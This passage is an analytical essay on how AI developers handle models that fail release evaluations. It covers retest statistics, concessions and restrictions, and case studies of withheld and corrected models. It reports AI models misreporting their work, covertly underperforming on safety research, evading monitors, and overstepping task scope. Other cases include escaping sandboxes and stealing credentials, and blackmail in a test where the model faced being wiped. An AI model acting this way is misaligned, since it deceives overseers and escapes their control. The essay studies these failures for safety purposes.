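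For a model, a documented cause might be a log showing that the search tool was down, or a blind review that overturned the grader's verdict, but not a claim that the model usually does better. The developer has to keep the checkpoint, prompts, full transcripts, harness settings and grader version so that the failure can be investigated.

### The odds of passing by trying again

Now suppose that a model truly fails 8% of the time and the limit is still 5 failures in 100 trials. If the trials are independent, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

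C(100, *k*) × 0.08<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.92<sup>100 − *k*</sup>

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials fail. For *k* from 0 to 5 this gives about 0.0002, 0.0021, 0.0090, 0.0254, 0.0536 and 0.0895, which add up to 0.18. The model should fail, but it passes about 18% of single runs.

A model that fails a single run with probability 0.82 fails five independent runs in a row with probability 0.82<sup>5</sup>, or 0.37, so it has about a 63% chance of passing at least one. With ten runs, the chance is 86%. A developer who stops at the first pass and reports only that run will probably release the model unchanged, without falsifying any result.

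Combining the runs removes most of the problem. Five runs make 500 trials, with a limit of 25 failures.

| True failure rate | Passes a single run | Passes at least one of five runs | Passes on the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (should pass) | 79% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 8% (should fail) | 18% | 63% | 0.6% |

The combined total is also fairer to the good model, which now fails 11% of the time instead of 21%.

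This suggests that the developer should set the number of reruns before seeing any results, compare the total failures across all runs with a single limit, and report each run separately. The total should include the run that prompted the investigation. The developer may exclude a run from the total only if the test had a documented fault, and should still report that run and the reason for excluding it. The number of trials a modified model needs depends on how small a difference the test has to detect.

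A run of 100 trials estimates a rate, and pooling runs improves the estimate. The FDA's guidance warns against averaging a failed result with later passes, but a chemical assay measures one quantity, and each result ought to be within the limits. In the FDA's example, the specification is 90 to 110% and the results are 89, 90 and 91. Their average is just within the limits, but the two retests tend to confirm that the first result was right. Results of 80, 85 and 105 have the same average and suggest that the test itself is unreliable.

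The FDA's concern that averages hide variation still applies to models, so the developer should report each run. Suppose five runs produce 3, 4, 2, 3 and 13 failures. The total of 25 just passes. But a model with a 5% failure rate would produce 13 or more failures in only about one run in 700, so something probably went differently in the last run, and the developer should find out what. Pooling also doesn't help when the criterion allows no failures, because one confirmed case is enough to fail the model.

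### Passing results need the same scrutiny

The 0.6% in the table assumes that all five runs take place regardless of the first result. In practice, developers usually rerun an evaluation only after a failure. If they never rerun passes, the model with the 8% failure rate still has an 18% chance of passing its first run and not being tested again. No rerun rule can bring the overall rate of false passes below 18% unless it also applies to passes.

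Reviewing only the failures introduces bias. Suppose a grader flags 8 responses out of 100, and a careful review finds 4 of the flags wrong. The model now has 4 failures, few enough to pass. But if the grader also missed 3 unsafe responses among the 92 that nobody reread, the true count is 7. Auditors also tend to look only at failures. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their audit gives no estimate of how many passes were wrong.

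In tests of dangerous ability, a broken environment is likely to produce a false pass, because anything that hinders the model lowers its score. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). If a test of dangerous ability had a similar gap and failed any model that scored above 80%, the model would pass with the standard harness and fail with the adapter, and nobody would have a reason to investigate the pass.

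Neglecting passes is hard to justify, because a false pass usually does more harm than a false failure. A false failure wastes time and may lead to an unnecessary modification. A false pass puts a faulty model into use, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them. The FDA advises caution even about a low result that is within the limits, and a model with 5 failures when 5 are allowed deserves similar caution.

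Some checks on passes take little effort. Reviewers can read a random sample of passing transcripts alongside the failing ones, without knowing which are which. The developer can also run the test on a model that ought to fail it, such as a helpful-only checkpoint in a test of refusals. If that model passes, the test isn't working, and its other passes are in doubt. Neither check would reliably expose a model that behaved well because it recognised the test.

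## Choosing between release, restriction, rejection and modification

A developer that has confirmed a failure can release the model anyway, release it to fewer people or with more safeguards, hold it back until the safeguards improve, reject it, or modify it. If the developer learns of the failure after release, it can also withdraw the model. Many decisions combine two of these options.

An AI developer can usually grant itself a concession, whereas a factory that makes a bad batch of bolts needs the customer's agreement. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Users have no say, although they bear much of the risk. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl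 Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's willingness to stop a release but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

### Releasing the model anyway

A concession makes most sense when the shortfall is small and the model that people already use is worse. Suppose a developer requires a model to report, in at least 98% of trials where its search tool is broken, that the tool is broken. The new model does so in 97%, and the current one in 90%. Holding back the new model would leave users with the less honest one. The argument is weaker if the new model has more freedom to act, since an agent that can send email may do more harm with a 3% error rate than a chatbot with a 10% error rate.

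A proper concession records the criterion, the measured result, the reason for accepting it, and who accepted it. It also has a limit, such as an end date or a maximum number of users. The person who signs should not be the head of the team that built the model.

A developer can disclose a weakness without saying whether the model failed a criterion. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and it added monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. This is a reasonable case for release, and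 OpenAI made it openly. But users can't tell from it whether Astra fell short of a criterion, or when OpenAI would have to reconsider the release.

The harm from concessions tends to build gradually. If every release may be one point worse than the last, a model line that starts at 98% can fall to 93% after five releases without anyone approving a five-point drop. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern at NASA, where engineers before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had come to accept damage to the booster seals because earlier flights had survived it. A developer can guard against this by comparing each model with the original criterion as well as with its predecessor.

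### Restricting access or adding safeguards

Restriction suits a model that failed because it is too capable for general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), some cybersecurity customers received it on 3 September and other paying customers were to follow, except those on the cheapest plan, while free users were excluded. OpenAI had announced beforehand that a group of testers would be the first to use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. For a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to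 a smaller group that it had approved separately.

This approach lets defenders benefit from a dangerous ability before attackers have it, and starting with a small group of users helps the developer see problems early. But the restrictions also hinder honest customers. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its extra security checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

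Vetting customers helps much less when a model failed because of what it tends to do, since the model can overstep even when the customer is honest. A bank may pass every background check and still have far more to lose than a hobbyist if an agent takes a password without permission. The developer needs to restrict what such a model can reach, for example by cutting off internet access, letting it read files but not change them, or requiring a person to approve each payment. A monitor can help too, as long as the model can't evade it.

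The developer's own staff are also users. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then limits their internal deployment for an initial period before making them widely available as coding agents. These steps matter because many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

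### Holding the model back until safeguards improve

During a hold, the developer works on the protections around the model without changing its weights. This is a good choice when the model has no defect, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the tests that were run on the model without those protections. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra combined a hold with a modification. OpenAI added monitoring and protections against misuse, but it also changed the weights by training the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably.

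On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

A developer that withholds a model "until the safeguards improve" should decide in advance what result will end the hold. For example, it might require that outside testers spend 200 hours attacking the filter without obtaining a working weapon design. Without such a condition, the developer can always point to some improvement, and it may end the hold because a competitor has released something. The person who can end the hold should also not be someone whose sales depend on it.

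A hold also doesn't fix a bad tendency by itself. A model that misreports its work in September will pose the same problem in December unless someone changes the model or finds a safeguard that catches the false reports.

### Rejection and modification

Rejecting a model means only that the developer will not ship that checkpoint. Unlike a factory that scraps a bolt, the developer still has the rejected model's weights, along with the training data, the tests and the base model it started from.

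The developer can therefore choose how far back to go. It can continue training the failed checkpoint, which is the quickest option and the most likely to preserve the model's improvements. It can return to the base model and repeat the post-training with different data or rewards, which removes whatever the first round introduced but produces a new model that may have its own faults. Or it can replace the base model too, at enormous expense. If the fault comes from pre-training, only replacing the base model removes its source, though later training may still suppress the behaviour.

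Engineers routinely modify models without needing special authority, but someone else should have to agree that the modification worked. The main danger, as Barez explained, is that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying issue. The developer therefore needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

A modification can also reverse only part of a decline in a model's safety. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse. In his review of the release on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that this addressed only part of the problem.

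### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been a few days or weeks from launch. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it often presents new models, began the next day. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026).

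The model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones, and better at writing and at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had regressed compared with its predecessor. It was less honest with users about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

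Jain connected the second fault with an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

Suppose an agent has to update a spreadsheet and finds the file locked. A lazy agent stops, an overreaching agent searches the network for the password, and a good agent tells the user that the file is locked and asks what to do. If training rewards only a finished spreadsheet, only the overreaching agent gets the reward. If the developer then penalises every use of a password, the result may be a lazy agent again. The two faults also make each other worse, because a user who receives a false account of the work can't tell that the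 agent exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI set a higher standard for release than for use inside the company. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (2026), Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe in both settings but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Jain did not say how far below the bar the model fell. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision not to release the model in the Science Media Centre's collection, but noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

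OpenAI rejected one checkpoint but did not abandon the work behind it. Engadget reported that the company would look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, and build future generations of GPT-6 on the same base model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) also reported a plan to investigate the regression while continuing to refine the underlying model.

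### The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg (2026) described GPT-6.2 Astra as a new version of Astra that followed a scrapped update. It is unclear whether this version is a modified GPT-6.1 Astra or came from a separate training run. A new pre-training run is unlikely, given the short interval and the plan to keep the base model. But OpenAI could have continued training the rejected checkpoint or repeated the post-training from the base model, and the press reports are consistent with both.

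OpenAI has used the version number "6.1" for several models, one of which it withheld, so the number alone doesn't identify a model. On 26 October, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and it has also sold GPT-6.1 Sol.

If GPT-6.2 Astra was built from the rejected checkpoint, the old fault could survive in its weights, masked by the correction. If OpenAI started again from the base model, evaluators re-verifying the new model have less reason to suspect that the old fault remains and more reason to look for new ones.

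OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those involving long tasks with tools. However, the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An agent might report that it has moved a company's customer records without mentioning that 300 of them failed to copy. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated, which makes its similar scores less reassuring. SecureBio retested the model's biology skills and found both improvements and regressions.

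OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for dishonest reporting, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in one respect reported less honestly than the model before both of them. These decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than lying about an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra may rarely make such omissions. It may also be a great improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's summary doesn't let anyone check whether the correction worked, because it compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra and gives no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the behaviours that kept it from release. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), makes the same comparison. OpenAI apparently had a relevant test in time, because its 7 October safety document for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), already had a section on "Blocker Deception", as does the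 GPT-6.2 card. Adding a row of results for the withheld model would have taken little effort and provided the missing comparison.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is also less reassuring than it looks, because Astra has reporting problems of its own. OpenAI researchers noticed it inventing obstacles, or causing them itself, when they gave it safety research to do. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how they followed up with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list when the researchers presented the task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the original sessions. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams,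 cautioned that they had no evidence of a strategy. Astra may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them.

Early users also complained about scope. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra commonly took on more than people had asked for, and that most of the feedback was negative. People who write about a model online are not a random sample, so their complaints can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But they are a reason to repeat the scope tests on the released model, using tasks like the ones users complained about.

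### Withdrawing a released model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but began restoring the previous version within days because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the following month that the updated model's formal evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. It suspected that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the influence of the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers, and promised to block future launches over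 behavioural problems even when it could not measure them precisely.

This was a failure of validation, because the criteria left out something important. The model would have passed the same tests again, so OpenAI needed a new test before it could verify a correction.

Withdrawal works well when the developer runs the model on its own servers and has kept an acceptable earlier version. It doesn't work for published weights, and it can't reverse the effects of advice people have already followed or messages an agent has already sent. Restoring the old version also restores its faults, which may include the one the update was meant to correct.

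Speed matters more in withdrawing a model than in the other decisions, so the developer should authorise staff on duty to do it without waiting for a committee. OpenAI already has monitors that page people who can stop Astra's internal work. According to Bensinger, the company also told two members of Congress that it was developing automated shutdown capabilities.

### A decision table

Four questions are enough to suggest a disposition in most cases:

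- **How severe is the fault?** It is severe if one occurrence could cause harm that nobody can put right.
- **Can the developer reverse the release?** It can if it keeps the weights on its own servers.
- **Does the developer understand the cause?** A plausible story isn't enough. The developer should be able to make the fault appear or disappear by changing the supposed cause.
- **Can the developer test a fix?** It needs a test that the faulty model fails, that nobody has used in training, and that the model is unlikely to recognise as a test.

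| Severity | Reversible release? | Cause understood, fix testable? | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Any answers | Release under a concession with an end date |
| Minor | No | Both | Modify, retest, then publish the weights |
| Minor | No | One or neither | Keep the weights private and offer the model through the developer's servers, under a concession |
| Severe | Either | Both | Hold the model, modify it or its safeguards, then retest |
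| Severe | Yes | Cause only | Restrict the model to uses in which the fault can do little harm |
| Severe | No | Cause only | Hold the model and do not publish the weights |
| Severe | Either | Test only | Hold the model and look for the cause |
| Severe | Either | Neither | Reject the checkpoint |

When a model fails because it is too capable, the fix is usually a safeguard. If the developer can test the safeguard, it should withhold the model while it builds the safeguard and tests the two together, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If a severe fault appears in a model already in use, the developer should withdraw the model before consulting the table.

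The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra is severe because an agent that uses outside services without permission could expose private data or damage someone else's system. If it also misreports its actions, the user may find out too late to limit the damage. OpenAI could have reversed a release, since it would have run the model on its own servers. OpenAI did not understand the cause of the fault, since it announced an investigation to find it.

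The last question is harder to answer. OpenAI's tests had revealed both regressions, so it could measure whether a modified version scored better. But GPT-6 Astra already showed evaluation awareness, and its successor probably did too. If OpenAI believed that its tests would still be informative after further training, the recommendation in the table is to hold the model while looking for the cause. Otherwise, the recommendation is to reject it. OpenAI cancelled the release, kept the base model and began an investigation, which falls between the two. Restricting the model to vetted customers would have been a poor choice, because the fault did not depend on who was using it.

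The right decision about GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out obstacles depends heavily on the first question, which is how severe the fault is. If it is minor, the table recommends a concession, which is close to what OpenAI did when it released the model and disclosed the problem. If it is severe, the table rules out a general release. Someone who wants to ship a model will be tempted to call its fault minor, so the developer should write down examples of minor and severe faults before the evaluation begins.

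### Does commercial pressure favour modification?

Rejecting a nearly finished model delays revenue and gives competitors time to catch up, while modifying it could allow a release in a few weeks. A developer under pressure may therefore modify a model it ought to reject, and keep modifying it until it passes. OpenAI had reasons to hurry in the autumn of 2026. It was trying to win business customers from Anthropic, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion while Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, as Bloomberg reported.

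Simple arithmetic shows why repeated modification is risky. Take again the test that allows 5 failures in 100 trials, which the sound model passed in 79% of runs and the faulty one in 18%. Suppose the developer doesn't understand the fault, so each attempted fix has only a 10% chance of producing a sound model. In 1,000 attempts:

- 100 produce a sound model, and 79 of these pass.
- 900 leave the model faulty, and 162 of these pass.

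Of the 241 models that pass, 162 are faulty, or about two in three. A developer that keeps trying until it gets a pass will need about four attempts on average, and will then probably release a faulty model. If it understands the cause well enough for half its fixes to work, the faulty share drops to 19%. Increasing the test to 500 trials, with a limit of 25 failures, reduces the faulty share to about 6% even when only one fix in ten works. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody trains the model on the test. In practice, engineers learn from every failed attempt, which helps them fix the fault, but they also learn which changes improve the test result, and those changes may not fix it.

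The case for modification is that a faulty model may be correctable, and rejecting it throws away real improvements. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult work, and a correction that kept this ability while teaching the model to ask permission would have been better for users than starting again. Baronchelli compared the withheld model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would think of releasing. A carmaker can replace faulty brakes and keep the car, but a model has no separate part that corresponds to the brakes. The comparison therefore supports withholding the model but does not settle whether to correct it or start again.

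A developer that rejects a model still wants a product, so it trains another, which has to pass the same imperfect test. If the new model is no more likely to be sound than a modified version of the old one, rejection adds expense without improving safety. Rejection is worthwhile when the developer has reason to think that a fresh start will do better, for instance because it has traced the fault to a reward that it can now leave out, and several attempts to correct the failed checkpoint have not worked.

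OpenAI gave up an imminent launch just before its own conference, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument from commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because OpenAI had a related model on sale 50 days later. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference in outcome between the two models came from better behaviour and how much from a more lenient judgement.

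Developers can reduce the pressure by borrowing the drug regulators' rule on retests. They can set a maximum number of attempts before the first modification, and reject the checkpoint if the last attempt fails. The limit should be low when they don't understand why the model failed. Attempts that the engineers abandoned after an informal test should count toward the limit, since they were also chances to pass by luck.

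## Modifying the model or the safeguards around it

A developer can modify a failed model by changing its weights or the safeguards around it. The table lists these changes from deepest to shallowest. Shallow changes are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse, but they leave more of the fault in place.

| Change | What it alters | Time and cost | How to undo it | Evidence it owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
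| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint with different data or rewards | All the weights, from that checkpoint on | Days to months, plus the discarded training | Return to the discarded checkpoint | Every release test, because the result is a new model |
| Fine-tune the failed checkpoint further | Potentially all the weights, usually by a little | Hours to weeks, most of it spent finding the right examples | Restore the previous checkpoint | The failed test, tests unlike the new training examples, and a check for side effects |
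| Remove knowledge or edit weights directly | Selected weights | Minutes to days | Subtract the edit or restore the checkpoint | As for fine-tuning, plus attempts to bring the knowledge or behaviour back |
| Change the system prompt | The instructions that the model reads before the user's message | Minutes | Delete the text | Tests with the new prompt, including attempts to override it |
| Add a classifier | What reaches the model, the user or the model's tools | Weeks | Switch it off | Attacks on the whole system, the rate of false alarms, and a list of routes that bypass it |
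| Narrow access | Who can use the model and what it can reach | Hours to days | Widen access again | Proof that the limits hold |

The times are rough, and they leave out the retest, which may take longer than the change.

### Changes to the weights

In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company went back three days to a checkpoint that predated these habits, changed the training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards) and resumed training. The best reason to go back is that it removes a habit instead of training over it. Anthropic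 lost only three days of training because it noticed the habits early. If it had found them in the final tests, the same correction might have meant discarding most of the run.

Fine-tuning the failed checkpoint further can take little time, but someone has to find training examples that correct the fault itself and not just the way it appears in one test.

When a model is too capable, for instance because it has learned too much about pathogens, the developer can try to remove the knowledge by training the model until it no longer answers questions on the subject. But a low score afterwards may mean only that the training suppressed the knowledge. One way to check is to train the model briefly on a few related examples. If it then correctly answers questions that those examples don't cover, the knowledge was still there.

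### The Safety Direction Adapter

A developer can also edit weights by formula, without any training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, wanted a patch for companies that download an open model after someone else has fine-tuned it. Such fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and the company may have neither the training recipe nor the budget to repeat the safety training. They make the patch from the original model, before anyone fine-tuned it:

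1. Run the original on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt.
2. In each layer, subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *v*.
3. In the fine-tuned model, change each selected weight matrix *W* in that layer by Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*<sup>T</sup>*W*), where λ sets the strength.

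The formula amplifies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* and doesn't change the rest. With λ at 0.2, an output of 1.0 along *v* and 3.0 perpendicular to it becomes 1.2 and 3.0. Finding the directions takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor for models with one to two billion weights. The same patch fits every model derived from the same original, and the company can remove it later.

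Han and Takahashi tested the patch on eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The original scored 55.8 out of 100 on safety, while the relatives averaged 50.9 without the patch and 59.3 with it. A broader average also covers cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability. On that measure, the original scored 40.2 and the relatives scored 36.1 without the patch and 38.4 with it, so the patch recovered about 55% of the loss.

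The results behind these averages varied considerably. On the broader measure, three of the eight models got worse. One of them lost 1.8 points, but gained 0.5 when step 1 used a different set of harmless prompts. In a family of models with 27 billion weights, safety rose by 5.6 points but willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 7.6.

The measurements are also uncertain. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to find the directions and tested on the rest, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of prompt. Three language models judged the answers and agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of them, and relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Nobody tried to jailbreak the patched models with attacks designed for them. A company could reasonably try the patch, but it would have to test its own patched model, because some models got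 worse and the published average doesn't show whether its model would. It would also need to protect the patch file, since applying it with the sign reversed weakens refusals.

### Changes outside the weights

Changing the system prompt is the quickest fix but often the weakest. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began frequently mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. When staff noticed this in GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt in Codex. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the references. Removing it is harmless in this case, but a prompt that users can edit gives no protection against a user who wants the forbidden behaviour.

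On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. By the end of August, Anthropic reports, it had a classifier monitoring its tests for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier.

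Classifiers protect only the copies of a model that run behind them. The models in the July incidents ran without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities, and some early customers also receive versions with reduced safeguards. A passing result for the model with all its safeguards doesn't cover these copies. The developer has to list who gets the model without the new classifiers, and either test those versions separately or control them in some other way.

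After restricting who can use a model or what it can reach, the developer needs to test whether the restriction works. For example, the developer can check whether an approved customer can give others access, or whether an agent without direct internet access can reach the internet through another program.

### Correcting the model and correcting the process

Quality engineers distinguish correction, which deals with the faulty product, from corrective action, which deals with the cause so that the fault doesn't recur. If a worn die makes bolts too thin, plating them until they measure 12 mm is a correction. The next batch will also be too thin unless the engineers take corrective action by replacing the die.

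A fault can pass from one model to the next, as happened when OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to conversations that didn't use the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of them.

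OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore corrected GPT-5.5 with a line in a prompt, and the corrective action benefited its successors. If OpenAI had changed only the prompt, the same fault would probably have appeared in every later model trained with the same reward or on the same outputs.

Anthropic took larger corrective action in April 2026, when it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Its teams had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and some environments rewarded cheating. It had also accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging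 from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and required each one to be re-certified after repair. Some faults were still missed, and in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments known to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorised attack. Because all 80 environments were faulty, the experiment shows that rewarded cheating can cause such behaviour, but not that the smaller share of faulty environments in a normal training run does. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause of its incidents.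 But Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary alignment evaluations hardly revealed the problem, so a developer that finds such environments in its training has good reason to repair the training process even if the model passes its evaluation.

### The blackmail correction

Anthropic's work on blackmail included both kinds of repair. In the original test, a model handles email for a fictional organisation. The emails show that the organisation is about to wipe the model and that the man responsible is having an affair, which the model can threaten to expose. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

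The researchers first investigated whether post-training was accidentally rewarding such conduct or had failed to remove conduct learned in pre-training. When they ran a reduced version of the post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This is consistent with post-training doing little to stop blackmail rather than teaching it. Nearly all the alignment training had consisted of chat without tools, whereas the blackmail test gives the model tools and lets it act. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model took the scenario for the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs in fiction do.

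They then tried several corrections on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
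| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | same improvement |

The 15% is surprisingly poor, given that all of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed an AI declining a temptation much like those in the tests. To get better examples, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its answers, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The new examples still showed good conduct, but the answers now explained why, and the rate fell to about 3%.

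The scenarios behind the 3% still resembled the tests, unlike the advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, the user might have a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by evading oversight. The AI has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the subject matter alone had little effect.

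The corrections differed most in situations unlike the tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on near-copies of the tests suppressed the behaviour in the tests without improving results on the held-out assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such near-copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

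Repeating only the three original tests could not have distinguished these corrections. With a criterion of, say, at most 5%, the retest would have passed the model at 3% and both models at about 1%, without showing that one of them would behave better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider training close to the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They do think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak.

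Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only production models it trained on the near-copies. A perfect score from Haiku 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than one from Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which concerned blackmail. The blackmail rate still fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic used these methods to change how it trains its models from Opus 4.5 onwards, so they were corrective action as well as a repair. Anthropic says its standard procedure is now to form a hypothesis about the cause, test it by experiment, look for a fix that works on a held-out test, and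 watch for unexpected effects when applying the fix to a full training run.

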